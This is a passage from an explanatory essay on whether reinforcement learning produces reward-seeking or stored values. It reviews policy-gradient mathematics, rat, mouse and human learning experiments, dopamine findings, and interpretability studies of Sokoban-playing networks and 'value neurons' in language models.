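The first choice contributes 2p(1 − p) to the average update, which favours left. The second contributes −4p(1 − p), which is twice as large and favours right. Training therefore always moves the policy towards right, and the policy approaches the worst possible total, −99. It also approaches the worst possible discounted return, −1, which is just the first reward because γ is 0. The outer discount would have removed the second choice's contribution, and the policy would have learned to go left.

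Extreme discounting keeps the example short, but Nota and Thomas say that similar ones exist with γ at 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. Sharing a parameter between situations is normal in a neural network. Their proof doesn't cover methods that reuse old data, rescale the gradient or add a bonus for randomness, and the missing factor makes no difference when γ is 1 or each episode has only one step. They acknowledge that methods without the factor work well in practice, for reasons that nobody has fully explained. The result shows that "the algorithm maximises reward" can be false for a particular algorithm and task, but not that reinforcement learning usually fails to increase reward.

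### In defence of the vocabulary

Sutton and Barto can reply that "maximise" usually states the problem to be solved. Their *Introduction* explains that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a class of methods and a field, and that confusing problems with methods is "the source of many confusions". A chess puzzle headed "White to mate in two" sets a task without implying that the white pieces want anything, and "the agent's sole objective is to maximise total reward" can work in the same way. This reading fits most of the phrases from the textbook, but not the statement in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward". That statement predicts the result of training, and Nota and Thomas's second learner is a counterexample to it.

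Mental words can also be useful summaries. "The robot is trying to reach its charger" replaces a long list of motor commands and lets us predict that the robot will go round a chair in its way. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on Sutton's *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016), Sutton adopted Dennett's view that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps people understand its behaviour. If that is what Sutton means by "goal", saying that a system has one implies nothing about its internal mechanism. But whether the word applies must then be judged separately for each system, and it wouldn't apply to the coin-tossing agent.

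Teachers use the same shorthand to make a lesson memorable. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) introduces badly specified rewards with the story of King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. The genie who grants his wish "optimizes according to the specification". The moral, that a wrong score can produce disastrous behaviour, passes Ringer's test. But the genie is a poor model of a learner in one respect, because it understands the wish and can carry it out at once.

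Another defence is that experts know what the words stand for and aren't misled. Nota and Thomas provide some evidence against this. They examined the papers behind all eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight algorithms leave out the outer discount, but only one paper mentions this. Two papers make false statements about the gradient, including the one that introduced the A3C algorithm, which had 2,859 citations by February 2020. A third overstates an earlier result, and three more make claims that Nota and Thomas consider misleading. These errors are mathematical, so the review can't show that mental wording caused them or that the experts believed their programs had desires. It does show that specialists and reviewers can overlook the difference between the objective a paper states and the update its software performs.

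Plainer terms have problems too. "Selection" suggests keeping or discarding whole variants, which fits dog breeding better than policy-gradient training. When nobody identifies the reinforcer, "reinforcement" can become as empty as Chomsky said it was. Turner's "cognition-updater" presupposes, without argument, that the network has cognition to update. A formula avoids these suggestions, but few people can think in formulas for long, so the practical remedy is to check whether an argument still works when reworded.

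Abel and colleagues would keep much of the vocabulary. They recommend reinforcement learning as a basis for the science of intelligent agents because it considers a whole "goal-directed agent". They propose studying learners that keep adapting, whereas the field has concentrated on learners that find a solution and stop, and they cite the textbook's line about always trying to increase reward in support. They would also let researchers state goals in forms besides reward, such as constraints or logical conditions. Their remaining proposal, an agreed mathematical model of an agent to match the one for environments, could do the most to clarify words such as "try". Researchers could use such a model to specify what a system must do or contain to count as trying, and then check whether a particular network meets the definition.

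## What the accounts predict, and tests on animals and people

An engineer can read a robot's software to find out whether it stores values. Nobody can read a rat's nerve connections like that, so experimenters change one part of a task after training and watch how the rat's behaviour changes. This can tell the competing accounts apart only if they predict different behaviour, and in many popular tasks they don't.

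### What three learners would do

Three hypothetical animals have learned to press a lever for food. A *forecaster* has learned that pressing brings pellets, and decides whether to press by how much it values pellets now. A *value-storer* keeps a single number for pressing, an estimate of return learned from past rewards, with no record of what those rewards were. A *strengthener* has only become more likely to press, like the robot trained with REINFORCE. Of the five senses of "evaluation", the forecaster and the value-storer both have a value used in choosing, while the strengthener has no stored value.

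Two tests can distinguish the accounts. In a devaluation test, the experimenter removes the lever after training and makes the food unattractive. The experimenter then returns the lever, but pressing it delivers no food, so the animal can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to bad food.

In a transfer test, the animal or person first learns about two pairs of pictures. In the first pair, choosing picture A brings a reward 90 per cent of the time and choosing B 60 per cent. In the second, choosing C brings a reward 40 per cent of the time and choosing D 10 per cent. The experimenter then offers a choice between B and C for the first time.

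| Learner | Lever test after devaluing the food | B (60%) against C (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Presses less from the start | Chooses B |
| Value-storer | Keeps pressing until unrewarded presses lower the stored number | Chooses B |
| Strengthener | Keeps pressing, though it may slow down as presses go unrewarded | Can choose C |

The last prediction looks odd but follows from the formula for the average change in a two-action policy, which depends only on the difference between two payoff rates. That difference is 30 percentage points in both pairs, so on average both pairs train the strengthener equally. Suppose that by the end of training the value-storer and the strengthener each choose the better picture in a pair 80 per cent of the time. If both turn their numbers into choices by the softmax formula, this happens:

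| | A | B | C | D | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Chooses B 72% of the time |
| Strengths | +0.69 | −0.69 | +0.69 | −0.69 | Chooses C 80% of the time |

B was the worse picture in its pair and C was the better one, and the strengths record nothing else.

The strengthener favours C only if it keeps a strength for each picture. If it has learned a separate policy for each pair, its training doesn't affect how it chooses between B and C, so it will choose at random. A value-storer can also favour C if it stores how much better or worse a picture is than the average of its pair. B would then have a value of −0.15 (0.60 − 0.75) and C a value of +0.15 (0.40 − 0.25). So a preference for C is evidence that the chooser doesn't store absolute values, but doesn't show that it stores no values.

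Simple bandit tasks can't distinguish even the basic versions of these accounts. With only A and B to choose from, the value-storer and the strengthener both come to choose A, whether the numbers behind their choices are 0.9 and 0.6 or +0.69 and −0.69. Some transfer tests have the same weakness. If the pictures in three pairs are rewarded 80 and 20, 70 and 30, and 60 and 40 per cent of the time, ranking all six by reward rate gives the same order as ranking them by strength. *How pupil responses track value-based decision-making during and after reinforcement learning* reports that 34 people's choices in a transfer test followed the reward rates from training. In a design of this kind, both a value-storer and a strengthener would choose that way.

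### Devaluing a food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson reported two experiments on hungry rats that had learned to press a lever for food. One group received sucrose pellets paired with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, and after several pairings they ate fewer pellets. A comparison group received the pellets and the injections at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, but without getting any pellets, the first group pressed it less than the comparison group.

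Because the illness had never followed a press, the usual learning rules could not have used it to lower a stored value for pressing or weaken the habit. The simplest explanation is that the rats had learned separately that pressing brings pellets and that these pellets are bad, and then combined the two. This meets the stricter definition of an attitude, since the rats adjusted without further training on the lever. Devaluation is some of the best evidence that a reinforced animal can assess outcomes, but it doesn't show that the rats needed this ability to learn to press.

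The result also depends on how long training lasts. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the standard design, in which rodents get either moderate or extensive training. The experimenter then devalues the training food for half of them, either by pairing it with illness or by letting them eat their fill. The other half go through the same procedure with a different food. Moderately trained animals press less for a devalued food, but extensively trained animals keep pressing. Psychologists call this persistence a habit. It rules out the forecaster but not the other two learners.

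In people, the shift from foresight to habit has been hard to produce in the laboratory. *A Sequential Sampling Approach* says that researchers have replicated the effect of extensive training in animals and humans. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, in which long practice failed to make people's responses more habitual. Two used a task in which people responded to avoid something unpleasant, one used a task designed to detect slips of action, and two repeated a procedure that had worked for another laboratory in 2009.

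People may also keep responding because the devaluation was too weak. Someone who has eaten plenty of crisps may still quite like them and press for more because they expect to enjoy them. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that when the devaluation is too weak, researchers wrongly classify goal-directed actions as habits. Stopping is therefore stronger evidence that a person used foresight than continuing is that they didn't.

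### Habits that ignore the outcome

For years, computational models treated habits as the work of a value-storer. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a different model in *Habits without values* (2019). Their rule for habits has no term for reward. Each time the animal acts,

strength of the action taken becomes strength + step size × (1 − strength)

strength of every other action becomes strength + step size × (0 − strength)

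With a step size of 0.1, an action that starts at zero reaches a strength of 0.65 after ten repetitions in a row and 0.99 after fifty. The two-button automaton used the same arithmetic, but only after a reward. Here the strength rises whether or not the action is rewarded, so this rule is a more extreme strengthener than REINFORCE.

An animal with only this rule would repeat whatever it happened to do. The full model adds a second controller, which selects actions by expected reward, and an arbiter, which sets how much weight each controller gets. At first, the rat presses because pressing brings food. Repeated pressing builds a habit, which eventually continues regardless of the food. *Habits without values* shows that the model reproduces the persistence after devaluation, persistence when food starts to arrive whether or not the rat presses, and people's common tendency to repeat their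 last choice.

Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that William James, Thorndike and later psychologists described habits that form through repetition, whether or not reinforcement follows. Thorndike had a law of exercise alongside the law of effect. But the evidence in *Habits without values* is indirect. The researchers tested the question with a computer simulation instead of living creatures, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). A simulation that reproduces known findings shows that habits could work without stored values, but a learner that stores values can reproduce several of the same findings.

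### Transfer tests on people

The human experiment closest to offering B against C used losses as well as gains. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, describe how Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn which of two options more often brought a reward, and which of two others less often brought a punishment. After each choice, people saw the outcomes of both options. In the test, they chose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one. They tended to take the less punishing one, which had been the better option in its own pair, although it could bring a loss but never a reward. Hayden and Niv conclude that people had learned a policy, because stored values would have favoured the option that sometimes brought a reward.

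Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, ran a version with rewards only. People practised on two pairs of pictures, seeing the outcomes of both pictures each time, and then saw a new combination without warning. The table gives each picture's payoff rate, its training partner's rate in brackets, and the preference on the first test choice.

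| One picture | The other picture | First choice in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (partner 50%) | 50% (partner 30%) | No reliable preference |
| 80% (partner 20%) | 80% (partner 60%) | Preferred the one whose partner paid 20% |
| 60% (partner 10%) | 80% (partner 70%) | Preferred the one that paid 60% |

Klein and colleagues compare the last result to someone who has always drunk a mediocre wine alongside terrible ones and then, in a new restaurant, picks it over a better wine. A learner that stored absolute values would get all three rows wrong. *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar bias. When first choosing between two equally good options, about two thirds of people preferred one because of what it had been paired with. The bias was about as large for people who had seen only the outcomes of the options they chose.

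A strengthener that keeps a strength for each picture predicts every row of the table, and so does a learner that stores relative values. Klein and colleagues favour relative values, arguing that a policy learner would have to start again with each new combination and so could not prefer the picture with the worse partner. That objection applies only to a learner with a separate policy for each pair. Their other evidence is stronger. People who had chosen a picture more often in training were not reliably more likely to prefer it in the test, and a model with an actor and a critic predicted the test choices poorly. In 24 people scanned during the task, activity in the striatum, a deep region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, rose with the outcome of the chosen picture and fell with the outcome of the rejected one, as an error signal for relative values should. But Hayden and Niv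 cite a similar result by Li and Daw (2011) as evidence for policy learning, because a policy must also make one option less likely when it makes the other more likely.

Longer training could help distinguish these explanations. The relative value of a picture that pays 20 points more than its partner settles at 0.20, whereas a strength can keep growing as long as rewards arrive. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, included such a test among nine new tasks. They showed one group one pair fifty times, which paid 70 and 50 per cent, and another pair only thirty times, which paid 70 and 40 per cent. They recruited 351 people across the new tasks and re-analysed data from another 350, including two of Klein and colleagues' experiments.

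Across these tasks, the more often people had repeated a choice in training, the more they tended to favour it in the test. The model that fitted best adds an ordinary stored value to a bias towards repeating past choices regardless of outcome, like the one in *Habits without values*. Suppose again that people chose the better picture in each pair 80 per cent of the time. The repetition bias then settles at around 0.2 for B and 0.8 for C. Adding the stored values gives 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for B and 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 for C, so the model picks C over B even though it has stored the correct payoff rates. Choosing C in a transfer test is therefore weak evidence against stored values.

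Other data suggest that people keep some absolute information. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* tested 60 people on options that brought large or small gains or losses. In the transfer test, they chose the better option more often than chance. On average they preferred options that had brought gains, although the detailed pattern of their choices didn't follow expected value.

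After the test, most of Wagner and colleagues' participants also estimated how often or how much each option rewarded them. They gave higher estimates for options they had chosen more often, even when the true rewards were equal. Such an estimate can be mistaken, so it is an opinion in the strict sense. If repetition caused the higher estimates, some of these opinions resulted from behaviour instead of producing it. The correlation can't establish this, since people may have repeated an option because they already thought well of it.

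### Memory and habit in place of stored values

In a two-option bandit, avoiding the wrong button is the same act as repeating the correct one. When a task has three possible answers, a person can make two different mistakes, and an experimenter can check which of them the person repeats.

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven data sets with 594 people in total, including children from the age of eight and patients with schizophrenia. People learned by trial and error which of three buttons went with each picture, such as a cat or a cow. Some blocks had only two pictures, which are easy to hold in mind, and others had up to six, which are harder.

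Suppose button 2 is correct for the cat, and someone has pressed button 1 three times and then button 3 once. The two kinds of learner would tend to make different mistakes next time. The figures assume a step size of 0.2, starting values of 0.33 and starting strengths of 0.

| Learner | Button 1 | Button 3 | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-storer | Value 0.17 | Value 0.27 | Button 3 |
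| Outcome-blind strengthener | Strength 0.39 | Strength 0.20 | Button 1 |

In blocks with few pictures, people tended to avoid mistakes they had made before. In blocks with six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five data sets that included such blocks. In two of the data sets, people's late mistakes in the larger blocks were more likely to be ones they had already made often.

Collins had expected working memory, which is quick but soon forgets, to be backed up by a slow process that stores values. No version of that model reproduced the mistakes, even one whose slow part learned nothing from errors. Working memory still steered people away from past errors to some extent, even with six pictures, so the slow part had to push them towards those errors. The best model paired working memory with a slow habit that strengthened after "incorrect" just as it did after "correct".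 The same kind of model was also best in a version of the experiment with 34 people where the feedback was sometimes false.

The habit can't learn the task alone. In simulations of a two-option bandit, it chose at random however much better one option was. When working memory supplied half the influence on choices, the simulated person picked the better option more often, the habit built up around those choices, and the habit's policy came to look like that of a learner that stores values. This is another reason bandit tasks can mislead, because a value-learning model may closely fit the choices of someone whose slow learning ignores reward altogether.

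This is evidence against a stored value in the slow part of human learning, at least in this task. It isn't evidence that people learn without evaluating anything, because they used working memory to track which buttons had been correct and chose accordingly. Collins also cautions that a model with all three processes could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, though it fitted less well, and that other forms of value learning remain untested. When people do similar tasks and are later tested without feedback, after working memory has faded, their choices are consistent with value learning.

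Other researchers continue to treat the slow part as value learning. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*, from September 2026, uses the same task and assumes that values grow gradually with the history of reward. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, a 2025 study whose title gives its conclusion, also treats the slow part this way. In it, people did the task on a placebo and on two drugs that affect dopamine. If Collins is right, the drug effect on the slow part may not have been an effect on value learning.

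Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, asked more broadly whether any model that keeps one number per action, updated after each reward, can account for human choices. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options. Each option was worth between 1 and 100 points, and its value drifted over time. The dataset contained 617,871 choices. The researchers fitted models to most of the participants and used them to predict the choices of the remaining participants. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

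| Model | What it can remember | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | A value for each action, plus a tendency to repeat or switch | 60.6% |
| Same structure with flexible update rules | The same, updated by a small neural network | 60.8% |
| General recurrent network | Anything useful about past choices and rewards | 68.3% |

Allowing any update rule in the standard model made almost no difference, so the missing 8 percentage points or so come from limits on what the model stores about past events. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people use a richer memory of those events than a running estimate for each action. This counts against the simplest value-storer but doesn't support the strengthener, since one strength per action records just as little about the past. Someone who remembers that an option gave 80 points three turns ago and has been falling since may be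 assessing it more carefully than the standard model allows.

### Mice that adjust their actions directly

The human evidence for learning without stored values mostly concerns habits that don't depend on reward. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, 2023) looked for learning closer to REINFORCE, in which success changes behaviour directly. They held the heads of nine thirsty mice still and played a half-second tone, followed a second later by sweetened water. The water came whatever a mouse did, but over about 800 trials the mice learned to collect it sooner by getting ready during the wait and reacting faster when it arrived.

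Coddington and colleagues fitted a value-learning model and a direct policy learner of the REINFORCE family to each mouse's learning. The two models had the same number of adjustable parameters, and the policy learner fitted significantly better. They then built a larger simulation in which a network controls licking. After each trial, the simulation compares how quickly the mouse collected the water with how ready the network already was to lick, and adjusts the network's connections according to the difference. The network's readiness serves as the baseline, so the simulation has no critic with a separate estimate of future reward.

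Their simulation also treats dopamine in an unusual way. A dopamine-like signal sets the size of each update, and a separate error sets its direction. Suppose a mouse does worse than expected, with an error of −0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the update is −0.05. If extra dopamine doubles the rate, the update is −0.10, so the mouse abandons the behaviour faster. If dopamine were the error itself, extra dopamine would strengthen the behaviour. When the researchers changed the simulation so that the signal carried the error, it performed significantly worse. They also used light to trigger dopamine release of a natural size in mice, and reported several effects that value learning doesn't predict.

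This is the best evidence here that an animal's behaviour can adapt to outcomes without a stored value. It comes from nine mice on one simple task, and the comparison used a particular value model, so another might do better. The learning process also had to register how quickly the mice collected the water, which is at least a single-use estimate of success.

A different dopamine signal seems to strengthen actions without registering success. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to the left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. They recorded dopamine in the tail (the back) of the striatum. The signal rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording, and hardly responded to reward. It was also the same size whether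 the reward was larger or smaller than expected.

The signal fits what the researchers call an action prediction error:

action prediction error = action taken (1) − how strongly the situation predicted that action

If a mouse is equally likely to go left or right after a high tone and it goes left, the error is 0.5. Once it goes left 95 per cent of the time, the error for going left is 0.05. As this predicts, the signal shrank as the mice learned, and grew again when an unfamiliar hiss replaced the usual tone. *Habits without values* multiplies the same error by a step size to set how much an action is strengthened.

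Greenstreet and colleagues then used light to trigger dopamine release in this area as mice made a particular choice. Over a session, the mice became more likely to make that choice after the same kind of sound. Triggering the dopamine when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice also didn't prefer a place where they received the stimulation. So the stimulation reinforced a response without any sign that the mice sought the stimulation or found it pleasant. This is hard to explain if reinforcement works by giving an animal something it wants.

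Yet the signal could not have taught the mice the task. In a simulation, a controller that learned only from action prediction errors kept choosing left and right at random. An actor-critic controller trained on reward learned the task alone, and learned it faster when combined with the first controller. Experiments on the mice fitted these results. Mice with damage to the tail of the striatum learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance. Briefly switching off cells there had no significant effect early in training, and began to affect choices consistently once a mouse was getting more than about 65 per cent right.

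Repetition therefore preserves behaviour that something else has selected. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that the resulting connections store the long-term "value" of an action, because reward first led the mice to repeat these actions. Such connections resemble the beads in MENACE's boxes.

### The case for values in the brain

The main evidence for stored values also comes from dopamine. Jensen traces the standard interpretation to a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, which showed that dopamine cells in the midbrain fire according to the difference between the value an animal expected and the value it got. This difference is the reward prediction error, the same kind of signal that the pole balancer's critic sent to its actor. It explains why the dopamine cells came to respond to the light instead of the juice in the monkey experiment that Pober discusses. To compute this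 error, the brain must hold an expectation of reward, which is a stored value.

Greenstreet and colleagues' recordings support this interpretation for another part of the brain. In the ventral striatum of their mice, dopamine rose when a reward arrived and dipped when it didn't. The response to the tone grew over training, and surprisingly large or small rewards altered the signal as the standard theory predicts. When mice could choose freely between ports, triggering dopamine release in the ventral striatum made them favour the port paired with it, but triggering release in the tail of the striatum did not. A brain can apparently use both a dopamine signal that depends on value and one that is independent of it.

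The dopamine system also seems to learn about things that have no value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, trained 14 rats in three stages:

1. The rats met neutral cues in pairs, with A followed by B and C followed by D. No food was involved.
2. B now came with food, and D came with nothing.
3. The rats met A and C again, still without food.

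In the first stage, dopamine rose at every new cue and then declined as the cues became familiar. It declined faster for B and D, which were each preceded by another cue, than for A and C. When the researchers reversed the order for a second group of five rats, the response to B and D returned at once, because no cue preceded them any more. Dopamine therefore tracked errors in predicting neutral events before any of them had any value to the rats, so a rise in dopamine alone does not show that an animal has evaluated something.

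The third stage provides evidence of foresight. Rats with normal brain function spent more time at the food port during A than during C. A had never come with food, so the rats had no rewarded response to A to strengthen and had not directly learned a value for it. They seem to have worked out that A leads to B and B leads to food. Just before this stage, the researchers gave eight of the rats a drug that suppressed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. These rats still responded more to B than to D, but no longer distinguished reliably between A and C. The drug acted only during this final test, which suggests that rats normally make the connection when they need it. Like the devaluation results, this is evidence about values used in choosing and about attitudes, and it involves much more than a stored number for each cue.

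Many neuroscientists believe that the orbitofrontal cortex also represents the value of each option on a single scale, so that the brain can compare an apple with a car. Hayden and Niv argue that the evidence for such a scale is poor. Some cells do fire more for better options. But in an early study, cells responded weakly to a food when the alternative was better and strongly to the same food when the alternative was worse. Those cells seem to record which option the animal prefers, and that preference may result from choosing rather than guide the choice. Other cells fire less for better options, and most show no relation to value. Attention, surprise and planned movements also vary with how good an option is, so a cell that tracks any of them will seem to track value.

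People can also choose without a common scale. Someone looking for a flat might compare rents first and consider the neighbourhood only if the rents are similar. Hayden and Niv cite evidence that people who can look up the details of several options tend to compare them one feature at a time, instead of adding up a total for each.

Hayden and Niv's critique is narrower than its title suggests. It concerns the worth of a particular item on a universal scale, which they distinguish from the expected sum of future rewards that a critic learns. Someone could accept their whole argument and still believe that dopamine carries reward prediction errors. They describe how both could be true if the brain has an actor and a critic. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor's weights after long training might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal would always take one of the two best actions,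 but nobody could recover the amounts of juice from those weights, or even tell that the fourth action is as good as the third. The critic's stored value would have guided only the learning, as Fox and Loewenstein's account allows.

Hayden and Niv also propose a test for a common scale. If cells in the orbitofrontal cortex encode how much an option is worth, an offer of two pictures that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice should produce the same activity as one picture that promises 0.2. The combination must be new to the animal, so that the cells can't have learned to recognise it. A match would be much stronger evidence for a value used in choosing than the usual correlations are. When they published their critique in 2021, they knew of nobody who had run this test.

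## Evaluations found inside networks trained by reward

Researchers can record and change every number an artificial network computes, while neuroscientists can record only a small share of a rat's nerve cells. Researchers therefore have a better chance of finding out whether training by reward has produced an evaluation inside a network than inside a rat.

### Reading a quantity and changing it

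A probe is a small separate program that learns to read a quantity from a network's activity. To look for an estimate of success in the rubbish robot, a researcher would record the network's activity during thousands of attempts to grasp a cup, note which attempts succeeded, and fit a formula. With only two units, it might be:

estimated chance of success = 0.1 + 0.7 × activity of A − 0.2 × activity of B

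If unit A's activity is 0.8 and unit B's is 0.3, the probe reads 0.60. If the probe's readings predict the results of new attempts to grasp a cup, the network's activity contains information about success. But the robot may not use that information to judge its chances. Unit A might respond to nearby cups, which are easier to grasp, and affect only how far the arm extends.

In an intervention, the researcher changes the activity and observes the robot's behaviour. Reducing A to 0.3 lowers the reading to 0.25. If the robot then leaves this cup and goes to another, unit A affects its choice. The researcher should also make random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance may alter behaviour.

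An intervention that makes a network do something specific and predicted is also better evidence than one that makes it fail. Cutting a television's power cable stops the film, even though the cable doesn't store the film.

### A Sokoban player that plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level and −0.01 for every step.

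The designers gave the network no explicit world model and no search procedure. It has a memory and three layers, which process the board three times before each move. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels.

Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned, it would keep track of two things about each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the player will step onto the square again, and from which side it will do so next.
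- **Box push direction:** whether the player will push a box off the square again, and which way the next one will go.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The probes predicted these values from the activity that the network keeps for each square, while comparison probes used the board instead. When both kinds of probe were given a three-by-three patch, the activity probes scored 0.92 to 0.94 for each push direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the board probes scored about 0.4. The network's activity for a square therefore contains much more information about the future than the nearby board does.

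The readings form paths that connect boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Several paths grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, a direct route appeared first, but a longer one replaced it because the direct route was blocked. In another, the network changed which target a box would go to. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the paths became better predictions of what it did afterwards.

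They also tested whether the network might plan using a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They rejected this idea because probes for the move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes given the board.

For the interventions, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network chose the short option. The researchers added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

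| Layer changed | Player took the long path | With random patterns | Box took the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely between sets of random patterns, so the comparison figures are rough. But the network followed a different route to a solution, which is much harder to produce by accident than a failure.

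Interventions could also improve its play. In another 200 levels, the obvious first push blocked a corridor that the player needed later. The network solved none of these levels unless it had extra time to stand still first. Adding the right piece of the plan to the network's activity let it solve such levels without the extra time.

### What the critic contributed

A model-free network can still estimate values. Bush and colleagues' network has a policy head, which gives the probability of each move, and a value head, which estimates the return. They trained the two heads as actor and critic. Because both heads read the same layers, training on errors in the predicted return also changed the layers in which the network's plans appear.

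The study therefore doesn't show that a value-free method such as REINFORCE would produce a planner. Someone could test that by training the same network without the value head and looking for the same paths. But the value head doesn't choose the moves, so the player would move exactly as before if engineers deleted it after training. The plans must therefore affect behaviour through the policy head.

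The plans are less clearly evaluations. "A box will go left from here" is a prediction about behaviour, not a rating. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the network to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, but their direct evidence that it does so is mostly examples of the network dropping a poor route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) worked out much of how another Sokoban network of the same design plans. They found that its plans are visible without a probe. The network's memory consists of channels, each with one number per square, and many channels represent movement in a particular direction. Learned connections extend a path a few squares at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path and erases it. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with stronger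 activity suppresses the other.

Clearing the stored activity in these 59 path channels at each step caused a 57.6 per cent drop in the share of levels solved. Clearing the 37 other channels caused a drop of 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because clearing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare this activity to Q-values because it favours moves that lead to targets and counts against moves that lead to obstacles. But it doesn't match the reward, because the path channels don't register the length of a route. In their version of the game, reaching a target adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.1. If a box can reach a target in four pushes or eight, the undiscounted returns are 0.6 and 0.2, and accurate Q-values would reflect the difference. The network usually takes the shorter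 route because it finishes building that route first, and the finished route then suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this finding to make the network take the longer of two paths.

The path channels contain no opinion that steps are bad, though an onlooker might use such an opinion to explain why the network prefers short routes. They do contain something close to a value that guides choice, because the network rejects a route that runs into a wall before trying it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the value head estimates value by counting the active squares in the plan. If so, the estimate depends on the plan, and the plan can form without the estimate.

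### "Value neurons" in language models

Language models are harder to study because nobody can draw their plans on a grid. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for a simpler quantity, the chance that a model will reach the right answer if it continues from its current state. They call this the value of the state. A "neuron" in their study is one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next.

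The researchers trained a probe to predict this value from the activity of one layer, then removed the inputs it relied on least. With less than 1 per cent of the inputs left, the probe predicted about as well as before. They called the remaining inputs "value neurons".

Before the model starts writing, the probe's predictions are useful but only modestly accurate. Given one question that the model went on to answer correctly and one that it got wrong, the probe ranked the correctly answered question higher 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and question length alone gave 62 per cent. For the smallest model, length predicted better than the probe on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how hard a question looks. When it was applied at the end of the answer, the figure was mostly above 80 per cent.

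Xu and colleagues also describe "dopamine neurons", named after the cells thought to carry reward prediction errors in the brain. They had a model complete a partly written solution several times from the end of each paragraph and counted how often it succeeded. If it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it, the prediction error for that paragraph is about +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict large changes of this kind. In their examples, one neuron's activity rose when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. Across all the layers of one model, though, the average correlation between the probe's predictions and the errors was only 0.28.

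When software used this probe to pick the best of four candidates for each paragraph of an answer, three models solved an average of 72.3 per cent of maths problems, compared with 66.1 per cent when the software picked at random. But the software did the choosing, so the result doesn't show that the models themselves use the information the probe detects.

To address that question, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. The model normally solved 75.2 per cent of the maths problems.

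| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Silencing the layer 2 neurons also cut accuracy on easier maths problems from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, but hardly affected two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward. A small general disturbance could also explain the result, because it would have more time to build up over a maths solution, which may take hundreds of words, than over a recalled fact, which takes a few.

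The size of the drop is a reason for doubt. Students who lose all sense of how an exam is going can still answer the easy questions, so a model that solves 1.2 per cent of problems has probably lost more than its estimate of success. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that silencing a small set of "keystone neurons" also makes a language model's performance collapse, while silencing random neurons does limited damage. That pattern can show that neurons are important without showing what they represent.

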